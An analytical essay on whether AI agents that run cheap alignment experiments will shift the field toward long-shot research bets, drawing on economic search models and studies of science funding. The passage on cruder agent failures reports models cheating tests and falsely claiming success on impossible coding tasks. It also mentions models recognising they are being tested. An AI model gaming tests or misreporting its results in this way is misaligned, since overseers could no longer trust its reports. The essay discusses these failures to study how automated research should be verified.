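# Will cheap automated experiments shift alignment research toward more speculative bets?

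## What counts as a speculative bet, and what has become cheap

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out whether they do. Until recently, they did nearly all of this work by hand. They thought of a method, wrote the code, trained or prompted a model, and read the results. AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of this work for a small fraction of a researcher's wages. This could lead researchers to try more ideas that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. It could also lead them to favor questions whose answers a computer can score.

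The answer matters partly because the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, which includes alignment, has about 600 full-time researchers, up from about 300 in 2022 and growing at roughly 21% a year. The count comes from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and is probably low. One reader noticed that the analysis had revised earlier figures for past years upward, and guessed that the true current number is 50 to 100% higher. A change in the growth model explains some of that revision.

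Those few hundred people have many ideas to test. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's yearly survey of the field, sorts the work into about 70 agendas, each a line of research with its own question and method, and many have ten or fewer people working on them. Time may also be short. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls it "quite plausible" that a period of three months to three years will largely decide how AI turns out. If that guess is roughly right, an idea that waits ten years to be tested will come too late.

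### Three meanings of "speculative"

People call an alignment project speculative because it will probably fail, because it starts far from what the field already knows, or because it is hard to tell whether it worked. Often all three are true. They arguably are for agent foundations, the attempt to define agency, goals and concepts mathematically, and this overlap may be why people don't distinguish the three meanings. But a project can be speculative in one of these senses and not the others.

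A bet can be speculative because it has low odds of success. AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, searches for "negative alignment taxes", which are methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Researchers usually worry that making a model safer reduces its performance somewhat, so any one candidate will probably disappoint. Yet they can test a candidate with familiar methods. They fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a small set of examples) and run benchmarks for safety and ability, and the scores are enough to decide whether the candidate worked.

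A project can be far from existing alignment research without being a long shot. A handful of researchers, four by Arb Research's estimate, study how human learning might inform alignment. One of their projects tries to make a vision model's internal representation of images better match how people group them. The idea comes from psychology and owes little to the rest of alignment research, but agreement with human judgements is easy to measure and the odds of some improvement are decent. That makes the experiment a fairly safe bet, even though it belongs to a long-shot agenda whose stated aim is an "alignment moonshot".

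Other projects are merely hard to evaluate. AI companies write long documents on the values and rules a model should follow, and train the model on them. The technique is well known and will probably improve behaviour somewhat. No current test can show whether the same document would still work for a system far more capable than today's.

From here on, "speculative bet" and "long shot" mean a project with a low chance of success and a large benefit if it succeeds. An incremental project extends known methods and will probably give a modest result. The other two meanings are called "distance from existing knowledge" and "difficulty of evaluation".

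### The five costs of an experiment

Someone first has to find an idea to test. Building the experiment, running it and analysing the results takes human labour, and training and running models takes computing power. The outcome then has to be scored, meaning turned into a number or a verdict. Finally, checking whether a positive result is true takes more human time and further tests.

AI agents have cut these costs very unevenly, and the system in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives a fair picture of their progress. Four "librarian" agents first survey the literature on a given alignment failure. Five automated alignment researchers (AARs), each an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then work on that failure in parallel. In each round, an AAR reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web, ranks a few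 candidate methods and writes up the top one as a short paper. Once a monitor has approved the code, the AAR trains the target model within a fixed budget, and a separate evaluator scores the result on data that the AAR cannot see. The rounds continue for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

The labour needed to run an experiment has fallen most, because no person needs to write the training code or monitor the run. Hobbhahn separates "pipeline automation", where AI carries out procedures that people designed, from "research automation", where AI also comes up with the ideas. In 2025, Hobbhahn doubted that models were good enough for research automation. The 2026 agents do some of both, within a narrow setting.

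Ideas have become only partly easier to produce. The agents propose methods, but people pick the failure to be fixed, and it has to be "well-characterized", in the title's words. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes much the same division of work for the early stage of automation. Agents optimise against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models, while humans set the targets and the broad directions. Hobbhahn concludes from this that if running a project costs very little, choosing the project matters more, and some researchers might do better to write proposals for agents than to carry them out. This advice suits research that splits into many parallel pieces better than it suits long sequential projects.

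Agents make the labour of running experiments cheaper, but not the computing power. Every trial still trains or runs a model, and the agent itself uses processors while it works. Hobbhahn expects methods that need training at scale to be held up by limited computing power even when labour is abundant.

Scoring takes almost no human effort once a good benchmark exists, because the evaluator runs unattended. The effort shifts to building the benchmark. Without a benchmark, a person still has to read the results or trust a model to read them, and much of the saving is lost.

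The effort needed to check results has fallen least. Hiding the test data from the AARs guards against methods that work only on the examples they were tuned on, a common kind of false success, but it doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors made by AIs doing research to be harder to find than errors made by humans. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, including some that no reviewer thinks to look for. Their example is an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test recognize that it is being tested.

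Agents also fail in cruder ways. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are a poor guide to the everyday rate, because ordinary research differs from impossible coding tasks and both models have successors. But they show why an agent's positive report should be checked before it is counted as a finding.

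As an illustration, suppose an experiment used to cost 100 units: 10 for the idea, 60 for labour, 10 for computing power, 5 for scoring and 15 for checking. If agents halve the cost of the idea and bring labour and scoring close to zero, the total drops to about 30, and checking makes up half of it. Further savings on labour would then barely reduce the total. There will also be more experiments because each one costs less, so the total time spent on checking could rise even if each check takes no longer than before. Hobbhahn predicts that researchers will choose among thousands of machine-made proposals with little time to understand any of them.

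### What a number can settle

How much agents save therefore depends on the kind of task. A task is outcome-gradable if a number can score its success without human judgement. One example comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, which asks whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers and compute the "performance gap recovered":

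PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's score after training on only the weak model's answers. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between w and c. Bowkis and colleagues note that agents already optimise against this measure, though people devised it.

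Hobbhahn suggests another case, in which an AI system is placed in a complicated environment where the bad behaviour leaves a simple trace, such as a particular string of text in a particular file. A program can then search for the string and count how often a monitor, a second model watching the first, raised the alarm correctly.

Hard-to-supervise tasks are at the other extreme. They have no clear criteria of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A task without clear criteria can still be supervised if people judge it well. Hardly anyone could write down the rule for spotting a bus in a photograph, for example, but people are good at it. One hard-to-supervise task is judging how much an experiment on a model organism (a model deliberately trained to have a harmful trait) reveals about whether the next large model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden aim. Nobody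 can safely put the large model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to argue from substitutes, and experts disagree about how much the substitutes reveal about the large model.

Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise task. Steering means judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, so it includes deciding which long shots to back. As historical evidence, they note that whole fields have judged badly. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Physics had time to correct itself, but in alignment a wrong conclusion could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the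 mistake.

Much work lies between the extremes, and some that looks gradable depends on judgement calls. Automated red-teaming, in which agents attack a model to find its weaknesses, produces a count of successes, but a person or a model chose which behaviours to look for and how to read the transcripts. Whether work can be graded is also separate from how likely it is to succeed. A weak-to-strong method that recovered the entire performance gap on every task would be a long shot, but we could tell whether it had worked by measuring how much of the gap it recovered.

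### Where the effort goes now

To say that the field has shifted, one needs to know where it stood. Arb Research covers December 2024 to November 2025, before the 2026 system of librarian agents and AARs, and gives rough estimates of full-time researchers for most agendas. A selection:

| Agenda | What it tries to do | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models by training on their outputs | more than 500 "in some sense" |
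| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what a model is able or inclined to do | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to expose failures | 100+ |
| Safeguards | Block harmful outputs while a model is in use | 100+ |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into readable features | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply light interpretability tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 |
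| Control | Get useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| "Neglected approaches" | Prototype overlooked ideas | 15 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict rare, extreme behaviour from a model's structure | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | Find out how minds and models form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |

The ranges are wide and the agendas overlap, so the column can't be summed to get a headcount. The top row alone nearly equals the 600 researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the two figures are compatible only because they count different people. Arb includes the AI company teams that train models further after their initial training, whereas the growth analysis counts 85 safety researchers across OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several readers found that figure too small.

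Still, Arb's estimates for eight theory agendas total between 14 and 73 people, even with no allowance for overlap. That is fewer than work on reverse engineering alone. Arb's team spent only about two hours on each entry, used public information, and admits that the survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Such a survey would miss early, half-formed ideas, so the true baseline probably includes more long shots than the table suggests.

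The table also sorts work by subject, which is a poor guide to how likely it is to succeed. The goal of ambitious reverse engineering is a full account of a model's internal workings, while pragmatic interpretability is meant to produce tools that help with a particular problem soon. If fifty people moved from the first to the second, there would probably be fewer long shots, even though the number of people working on interpretability would be the same.

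*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The paper notes that shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 safety papers. It attributes the change to the field's move toward large language models and chat products, which began well before agents could run experiments. Theory's share was already falling, so a further decline after 2025 would not necessarily be caused by automated experiments.

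These figures are shares, and a share can collapse while the number of papers holds steady. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, a factor of about 29, so if the total output of safety papers grew 29-fold over the same years, it produced as many papers at the end as at the start. Cheap experiments could easily have a similar effect. If a field goes from running 100 projects a year, 10 of them long shots, to running 1,000 with the help of agents, 50 of them long shots, the number of long shots grows fivefold while their share halves. That is good news for someone who cares only whether one of the long shots succeeds, provided people can recognise the success. But it is a shift toward incremental work if the concern is where the field's attention and scarce checking time go.

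Who is choosing also matters. Researchers, companies and funders decide which questions to give the agents, and the agents then decide which methods to try. A team could give its agents an incremental target, such as a few more points on a known benchmark, and get back some very odd methods, or it could give them a long shot and find that they spent 48 hours on small variations of the first thing that raised the score. A leaderboard records only the agents' choices, not the ones people made before the run about which failure to fix and which benchmark to score it by.

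## The view that cheap experiments favour long shots

Some people expect AI agents to push alignment research toward long shots by giving researchers more time for them. Others expect agents to try so many ideas that long shots will be included. The two hopes often appear together, but they differ in whether researchers or agents make the risky bets. An economic model from 1979 lends some support to both.

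### Freed hours and brute force

Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". Their agents outscored two members of the team on weak-to-strong generalisation, at about $22 per agent-hour. They propose giving agents well-specified problems like this one and using the time saved to work on the vaguer bets.

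On this account, the field would take on more long shots even if agents did only incremental work. Suppose a researcher spends four days a week tuning known methods and one day on a half-formed theory of how models acquire goals. If agents take over the tuning and need one day of supervision, the researcher has four days for the theory instead of one.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, offers the second hope, that volume might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. A common objection to automated research is that models lack this taste. Anthropic replies that agents running many cheap experiments could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached, or succeed where that researcher would have given up. Wen and colleagues report successes in many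 directions that they had expected to fail, and think it debatable whether the field needs taste or just diversity. *Takes on Automating Alignment* (2026) is more sceptical, and suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. But that fits the brute-force argument fairly well, since it also attributes the agents' success to the number of experiments they ran.

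Many ideas remain untried. One proposal is to have an agent collect the experiment ideas on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, and carry out every one that looks feasible. Few competent researchers want to sift through strangers' suggestions when they could be working on their own ideas. Jacques Thibodeau of Coordinal Research, a small start-up, sought funding for something similar. Coordinal had gathered over 400 open questions in AI safety and was spending roughly $100 on each research target, excluding graphics processors. At that rate, the whole list would cost about $40,000. Coordinal has since folded, though that may have had little to do with its idea.

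Cheap experiments could also let people from outside the field contribute. *Automating AI Safety* proposes ready-made test environments, so that a researcher from another discipline could try an idea on a safety problem without first building the set-up.

AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, was already arguing for trying many approaches before AI agents could run the experiments. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach* (2023), it says that the most promising projects often have a low chance of success but very large potential benefits, and that the field may have settled on methods that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Its list of ten ideas ranges from copying the brain's mechanisms for empathy to using brain–computer interfaces to make alignment researchers more capable. AE Studio still describes its strategy as taking "many shots on goal",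 while the field's talent and money stay with a handful of consensus agendas.

According to a footnote to the 2023 plan, if 100 neglected approaches each have a 1% chance of proving crucial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it passes 99%.

The simple formula treats the approaches as independent, as AE Studio acknowledges. Suppose instead that they all assume future AI systems will work internally like today's, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 2% chance of proving crucial, and if it is false, none will. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 proves crucial drops to about 43%, and adding more approaches that share the assumption cannot raise it above 50%. Agents that try a thousand variations on one assumption would therefore add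 much less than the formula implies.

Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review lists three papers for AE Studio's programme. At three papers a year and one approach per paper, trying 100 approaches without agents would take more than thirty years. One reader of the 2023 plan called research agents "the ultimate meta-approach" to neglected ideas, which seems right if the obstacle is the labour of testing them.

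### What a lower price does to the order of tests

Running more experiments explains why a field would eventually test its long shots. The economic argument also implies that a researcher should sometimes test the long shot first.

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines a searcher, Pandora, facing a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown prize and costs money to open. Pandora can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found. In research, a box is a project and opening it means running the experiment.

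Weitzman proved that Pandora needs only one number for each box, its reservation value. To find it, suppose that she already holds a sure prize worth z. Opening a box costs c, and it helps her only if the prize inside, X, is worth more than z. The reservation value is the z at which the cost equals the expected gain:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation value first and works her way down. She stops once the best prize in her hands is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed. (This version leaves out delays and interest, which Weitzman includes.)

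Two projects, A and B, might each cost c to test. A is incremental and has a 50% chance of yielding 10, while B is a long shot with a 2% chance of yielding 100. For A, c = 0.5 × (10 − z), so z = 10 − 2c. For B, c = 0.02 × (100 − z), so z = 100 − 50c. The two z values are equal when c is 1.875. A comes first if c is higher than that, and B comes first if it is lower, even though A's expected payoff is 5 and B's is only 2.

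For any project that yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the reservation value is R − c/p, where c/p is the average cost per success. Projects like B take an average of 50 tests per success, compared with two for projects like A. Cutting the cost of a test by one unit therefore raises B's reservation value by 50 and A's by only 2.

Starting with B can make sense even though it is worth less on average, because if B fails, the researcher has lost only c and can still test A. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work on Weitzman's model, explains the order by how each test's result affects the searcher's next step. Once a test costs less than 1.8, a researcher who starts with A will test B whether A succeeds or fails. If she starts with B, there is a 2% chance that she can skip A.

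A 2% chance of saving one test isn't worth much. With c at 1, starting with B is worth 4.92 on average, compared with 4.90 for starting with A. The order also matters little in Weitzman's own example, which compares alpha, a technology certain to save at least 55, with omega, which has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Starting with omega is better, but only slightly, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for the reverse order.

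Whether B gets tested at all matters far more. When a test costs more than 2, B is never worth testing. Between 1.875 and 2, the researcher tests B only if A fails, which happens half the time, and below 1.875 she always tests it. A small drop in price can therefore move her from never testing a long shot to always testing it. At a cost of 1 per test, having B as well as A raises the value of the search from 4 to 4.92.

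The rule favours B only because B's prize is bigger. If every project aims at the same prize, R is the same for all of them, and Weitzman's rule becomes "first test whatever has the best chance of success per unit of cost". Unlikely methods for solving one fixed problem are then tested last. Lower costs make it worth testing more methods, but they don't move the unlikely ones earlier in the order.

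Pandora can also open as many boxes as she is willing to pay for, and alignment researchers may run out of time first. Weitzman warns that the rule can fail when the searcher can open only some of the boxes. A researcher with a single test should choose A, whatever the reservation values are. To see how the best choice changes with the number of tests, suppose that there are plenty of independent projects like A and like B, that a team must choose all its tests in advance, and that only the best result counts:

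| Tests the team can afford | Best mix | Expected payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 like A | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2 like A | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 like A, 1 like B | 9.4 |
| 4 | 2 like A, 2 like B | 11.2 |
| 10 | 2 like A, 8 like B | 21.3 |

Two projects like A already give the team a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. A third would add little, so the team does better to spend its next test on a long shot. If the same money now buys ten tests instead of one, the team in this example should run eight long shots instead of none. I think this is the most convincing form of the economic argument because it still holds when time is short.

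### One try or many

The table describes one team with one budget, but a field contains many teams, and what they do together depends on how many tries each has. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) compares firms that run a single experiment with firms that run several.

In their model, a project can fail in two ways. The approach may be a dead end, in which case every project based on it should fail, or the approach may be sound but the particular attempt may fail. Suppose approach a has a 50% chance of being sound, approach b has a 40% chance, and an attempt at a sound approach succeeds half the time. One attempt then has a 25% chance of success with a and a 20% chance with b.

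Suppose two firms have one attempt each and split the prize if both succeed. The first firm picks approach a. The second also picks a, because it expects 18.75% of the prize with a and 17.5% with approach b. Both attempts then fail if a is unsound, and the chance of at least one success is 37.5%. A single firm with two attempts gains nothing from a second success, so it tries each approach once, which raises the chance of at least one success to 40%.

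Agents might widen that gap by making attempts more reliable. If an attempt at a sound approach succeeded 90% of the time, two attempts at a would give a 49.5% chance of at least one success, and one attempt at each would give 64.8%. Even firms with a single attempt would then choose different approaches. When attempts are reliable, a failure probably means that the approach is a dead end, so trying it again has little point.

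Arora and colleagues test the model on 49,866 early drug projects that 3,845 firms ran between 1996 and 2023, counting each biological target as an approach. In markets where firms ran more projects each, the projects covered a wider range of targets. In Alzheimer's disease, 8 of the 18 firms that started a single project in 2007 and 2008 aimed at beta-amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, while Pfizer aimed two of its six projects at it. Markets with a wider range of targets were more likely to get at least one drug into human trials.

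The direction of the main result is clearer than its size. In the paper's introduction, one more experiment per firm is associated with a rise in diversity of 3.4 standard deviations, but the results section gives 1.65, and the regression coefficient and the spread of the data imply about 0.8. The result is also a correlation, and one more experiment would nearly double the average firm's total of 1.2 in a given market and year.

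Applying the result to cheap alignment experiments is an extrapolation, because Arora and colleagues chose drug development for its expensive experiments. They remark that if experiments were cheap, all firms would try several approaches, but they don't test this. Trying several approaches also doesn't have to mean making speculative bets. In their model, b has slightly worse odds than a and pays the same prize, so a firm that tries both isn't betting on anything very unlikely. In one respect, the data favour small players, since 54.9% of the experiments by firms with a single project were the first to try a target for that kind of disease, compared with 45.9% for firms with several.

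A lab with a hundred agents may not act like a firm with a hundred attempts, because an agent that tries only to raise its own score has much the same incentives as a firm with one attempt. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents mostly converged on methods that the literature already favoured. Someone probably has to assign the agents different directions to get the variety that the model predicts.

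### Where the argument could fail

Pandora keeps only her best prize, but the benefits of many alignment results add up. Anthropic's agents looked for a separate fix for each of ten failures, and a fix for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, doesn't replace a fix for deception. If payoffs add up, a team should run every project whose expected payoff exceeds its cost. Project B still becomes worthwhile once a test costs less than 2, but a team that can't run both should choose A. Weitzman also notes that a cheap, low-risk project may deserve to go first if it brings modest benefits while the search continues, as a method that makes today's models somewhat safer does. The case for long shots is therefore stronger for people who think alignment needs one breakthrough than for those who expect many partial safeguards to be enough.

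The argument also assumes that a failed long shot loses only what was spent on the test. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to AE Studio, objects that some alignment projects could do harm, and recommends making many bets while limiting how badly each one can turn out. One of AE Studio's ideas is to train models on signals from people's brains, which could teach a model to manipulate those signals. Weitzman's model can include a mild version of this risk, as a chance that opening a box causes an accident that ends the search and wipes out all the prizes. With c at 1, a 1% chance of such an accident lowers B's reservation value from 50 to about 33. That would still put B ahead of A, but the same chance of an accident that did lasting damage outside the lab would lower B's value much further.

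Pandora has to open a box before she can take what is in it, but an AI company can adopt a sensible-looking method without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that this freedom can change the order of tests and when to stop. In the example with A and B, it helps the long shot. The company would test B whenever a test cost less than 1.9, and if B failed, it would adopt A untested. That saves money, but it is an uncomfortable policy if A is supposed to keep a model safe.

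Pandora also learns what a box is worth as soon as she opens it, whereas alignment researchers often can't judge a result that quickly. Bowkis and colleagues argue this about hard-to-supervise tasks, and *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes 16-hour runs that each produce a couple of hundred findings of uncertain quality.

The example also assumes that both projects cost the same to test as costs fall. If testing A became free while testing B still cost more than 1.8, A would go first. Some evidence suggests that only part of the work on vague projects has become cheaper. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They showed little creativity in responding to flaws in the research design and were bad at backing out of dead ends,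 which is a serious weakness when most projects will fail.

The freed-time argument doesn't require agents to be good at long shots, since people would take those on. It does require that agents really free up researchers' time and that researchers spend that time on riskier work. Wen and colleagues offer some support for the first condition, since they spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would need to come up with them. They give no figures for how they or anyone else used the time saved. They also expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become designing evaluations, meaning metrics that agents can improve without gaming them. If they are right, researchers will spend many of the freed hours turning more problems into ones that agents can score.

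## The view that incentives matter more than costs

Researchers decide how to use the hours that agents save based partly on what will earn them their next job or grant. On this view, they avoid speculative projects because a failed project leaves them with little to show for their time. Cheaper experiments don't change that, so researchers will use agents to do more of what they already do.

In the earlier example, project A has a 50% chance of yielding 10, project B has a 2% chance of yielding 100, and the researcher keeps the whole prize. Suppose instead that most of B's benefits go to other people, and that a success with B is worth only 20 to the researcher's career. B is then worth testing only if a test costs less than 0.4, down from 2. Now suppose that every failure also carries a penalty of 0.5, because she has to explain it to whoever decides on her next grant. On average, B brings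 her 0.4 in rewards and 0.49 in penalties, so she loses by testing it even if the test is free, while A still brings her 4.75.

Agents can't make B worth choosing in this example by making the test cheaper. That would take a milder penalty or a larger reward. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025), a review of how funders treat risky science, mentions a comparison with figure skating, where few women attempt quadruple jumps in competition, arguably because the extra points over a triple jump don't make up for the risk of failing.

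### How far to go from what is known

Researchers may stay too close to what they know even when there is no penalty for failure. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2024) shows this with a model in which every possible question is a point on a line, with similar questions close together. The answer to each question is the height of a random path above its point. The path is a Brownian motion, which varies randomly but never jumps, so neighbouring questions have similar answers and distant ones may not. Knowledge is the set of points on the path that researchers have already found.

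At a distance d beyond the last known answer, the best guess is that the answer stays the same, and the variance of that guess is d. Between two known answers that are X apart, the best guess lies on the straight line joining them. At a distance d from either one, its variance is d(X − d)/X, which is smaller than d because the guess uses information from both sides.

Society acts on these guesses when they are good enough. Acting on a guess with variance σ² is worth 1 − σ²/q, where q measures how much uncertainty society will tolerate, and doing nothing is worth zero. A new answer is valuable because it also improves the guesses about the questions around it. For distances up to 4q, an answer at distance d beyond the last known one is worth

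V(d) = d − d²/(6q)

An answer close to existing knowledge adds little, and a very distant one leaves people guessing badly about the questions in between. An answer is most valuable at a distance of 3q from existing knowledge.

The researcher chooses a question and how hard to look for its answer. She searches a range of possible answers around her best guess, and succeeds if the true answer lies within it. Searching a wider range gives her a better chance of success, ρ, but costs more. The same chance also costs more for a distant question, because her guess is worse. She therefore maximises

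ρV(d) − η c(ρ) d

Here η is the price of searching, and c(ρ) is the square of the inverse error function, which climbs steeply as success becomes nearly certain. With q set to 1, solving for her best choice at three prices gives:

| Price of searching (η) | Chance of success | Distance from existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 2.18 |
| 0.069 | 90% | 2.69 |
| 0.0057 | 99% | 2.94 |

The price falls about a hundredfold from the first row to the last. As a result, the researcher searches much more thoroughly and her chance of success almost doubles, but she goes only 35% further from what she knows. Carnehl and Schneider prove that the distance always lies between 2q and 3q, so even if research were free, she would go at most 50% further than if it were very expensive.

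### Why moonshots need a reward

Carnehl and Schneider call a discovery more than 3q beyond existing knowledge a moonshot. The term refers to distance, so a moonshot isn't necessarily a long shot in the sense used here, though a more distant question is harder to answer with the same effort. A moonshot's main benefit comes later, when other researchers build on it.

A discovery at a distance of 6q, again with q set to 1, is worth about 1.15 at first, compared with 1.5 for a discovery at 3q. But the next researcher can then work on the question halfway between the moonshot and the old knowledge. Her guess there has a variance of 1.5, half of what it would be without the moonshot, and the answer is worth about 1.85. The two discoveries leave two gaps of 3q each, which is the most valuable length.

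A researcher would get none of that later benefit from a moonshot, so she doesn't attempt one. A patient funder would want her to, as long as research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. In an earlier version of the paper, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) calculate that as the cost parameter η falls from 1 to 0.1, the best moonshot for a fairly patient funder grows from between 5q and 6q to between 8q and 9q. A researcher left to herself moves only from about 2.1q to 2.6q. Cheaper experiments can therefore widen the gap between what researchers do and what would be best.

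The gap closes again if research becomes almost free. Researchers then take steps of nearly 3q and hardly ever fail, so they don't need a moonshot to guide them. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) also finds this for costless research. In the 2022 calculations, a moonshot of 6q stops being worthwhile once η drops below about 0.01. Someone who expects agents to make alignment research that cheap and reliable could reasonably worry less about moonshots.

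For prices in between, the 2022 version compares two ways of paying researchers. A grant lowers the cost of searching, while a prize pays out after a success and is more likely for a harder question. Grants alone can't move a researcher past 3q, because the immediate value of the answer falls beyond that point, so she wouldn't go further even if the search were free. A prize can make up for that loss, but the funder may still want to add a grant because grants make success more likely.

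Gross and Bergstrom describe a drawback of bigger prizes in *Rationalizing Risk Aversion in Science* (2024). When a project fails, outsiders can't easily tell whether the idea was risky or the researcher was lazy. Rewarding only results keeps researchers working, but it also pushes them toward projects that reliably produce results. Very large prizes could make them willing to take risks again, but their livelihoods would then depend heavily on luck, and scientists setting their own rules are unlikely to choose that.

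### When more money means fewer ideas

A fall in costs could even make researchers explore less. In *The Simple Economics of Discovery* (Banchio and Carnehl, 2026), a researcher divides a budget between exploring ideas and mastering methods. She doesn't know in advance which method each idea needs, but similar ideas tend to need similar methods. She makes a discovery if at least one of her ideas needs a method she has mastered.

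A researcher with very little money spends it all on ideas. Above a certain budget, she also buys methods, and every further increase makes her explore fewer ideas. This is because each new method brings her the same distance closer to the ideas she couldn't solve. Exploring more ideas also gives her more chances of a match, but the range of methods those ideas require grows only with the square root of the number of ideas.

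The effect can be large. If all the other quantities in the model are set to 1, a researcher with a budget of 0.44 spends it all on ideas and explores 0.44 units of them. With six times the budget, she explores 0.30 units, about a third less. If the price of methods then halves, she explores only about 0.08 units.

Agents that write training code and run experiments look a lot like cheaper methods, for which Banchio and Carnehl give the examples of simulation software and rapid prototyping. Banchio and Carnehl separately consider AI tools that suggest ideas. These tools lead researchers who explored few ideas to explore more, but researchers who already explored many ideas and had mastered some methods explore fewer.

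The model has little bearing on long shots as such, because every discovery in it is worth the same. A researcher could explore a narrow range of ideas that are all very ambitious. The model's result also depends on how quickly the required methods spread out as ideas get further from existing knowledge, and Banchio and Carnehl note that exploring ideas would be more rewarding if the methods didn't keep spreading. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an alignment team with a bigger effective budget will automatically try a wider range of ideas.

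### How scientists respond to rewards

The best-known evidence that rewards matter comes from American biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Hughes appoints people for five years and usually renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who loses the appointment still gets two years of funding while looking for other money. Hughes also funds people instead of projects, so they can drop an idea that isn't working. A typical NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers often want to see preliminary results.

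Hughes picks unusually good scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues chose NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the Hughes group. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's work changed over the same period.

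The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also moved to new topics more often and used more novel keywords. They published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this increase as a sign of riskier work, but total output rose by about as much, so such papers made up roughly the same share as before. The increase in highly cited papers and the moves to new topics are better evidence that the scientists changed what they attempted.

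It is harder to say that incentives caused all of this, because nobody assigned the appointments at random, and Hughes scientists gained money, prestige and good advice along with their freedom to fail. Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, suspects that the effect is too large to be true and doubts that a scheme for a small elite would work as well for everyone. The extra money is the main obstacle to separating the effect of incentives from that of costs. If Banchio and Carnehl are right, though, money alone would have narrowed the range of ideas that these scientists explored, so the lenient terms probably contributed to their move to new topics.

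Other studies look at what scientists choose under ordinary conditions. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans sorted biomedical papers by whether they connected chemicals in familiar or unfamiliar ways. Scientists passed up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work. Unfamiliar connections were more likely to succeed greatly, but they failed so often that the safer choice brought greater rewards on average. Rzhetsky and colleagues studied 30 years of biomedical research in a related 2015 paper and found that more risk-taking would have sped up discovery.

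Laboratory methods improved greatly over those 30 years, yet researchers still mostly chose questions close to familiar ones. This fits the view that cheaper methods aren't enough. But the studies didn't compare scientists who gained cheaper methods with similar scientists who didn't, and researchers might have been even more cautious without the improvements. Scientists also took more risks than they would have had they cared only about citations. Winners of 137 scientific prizes used the rarer strategies more often, so the hope of recognition may already offset some of the caution.

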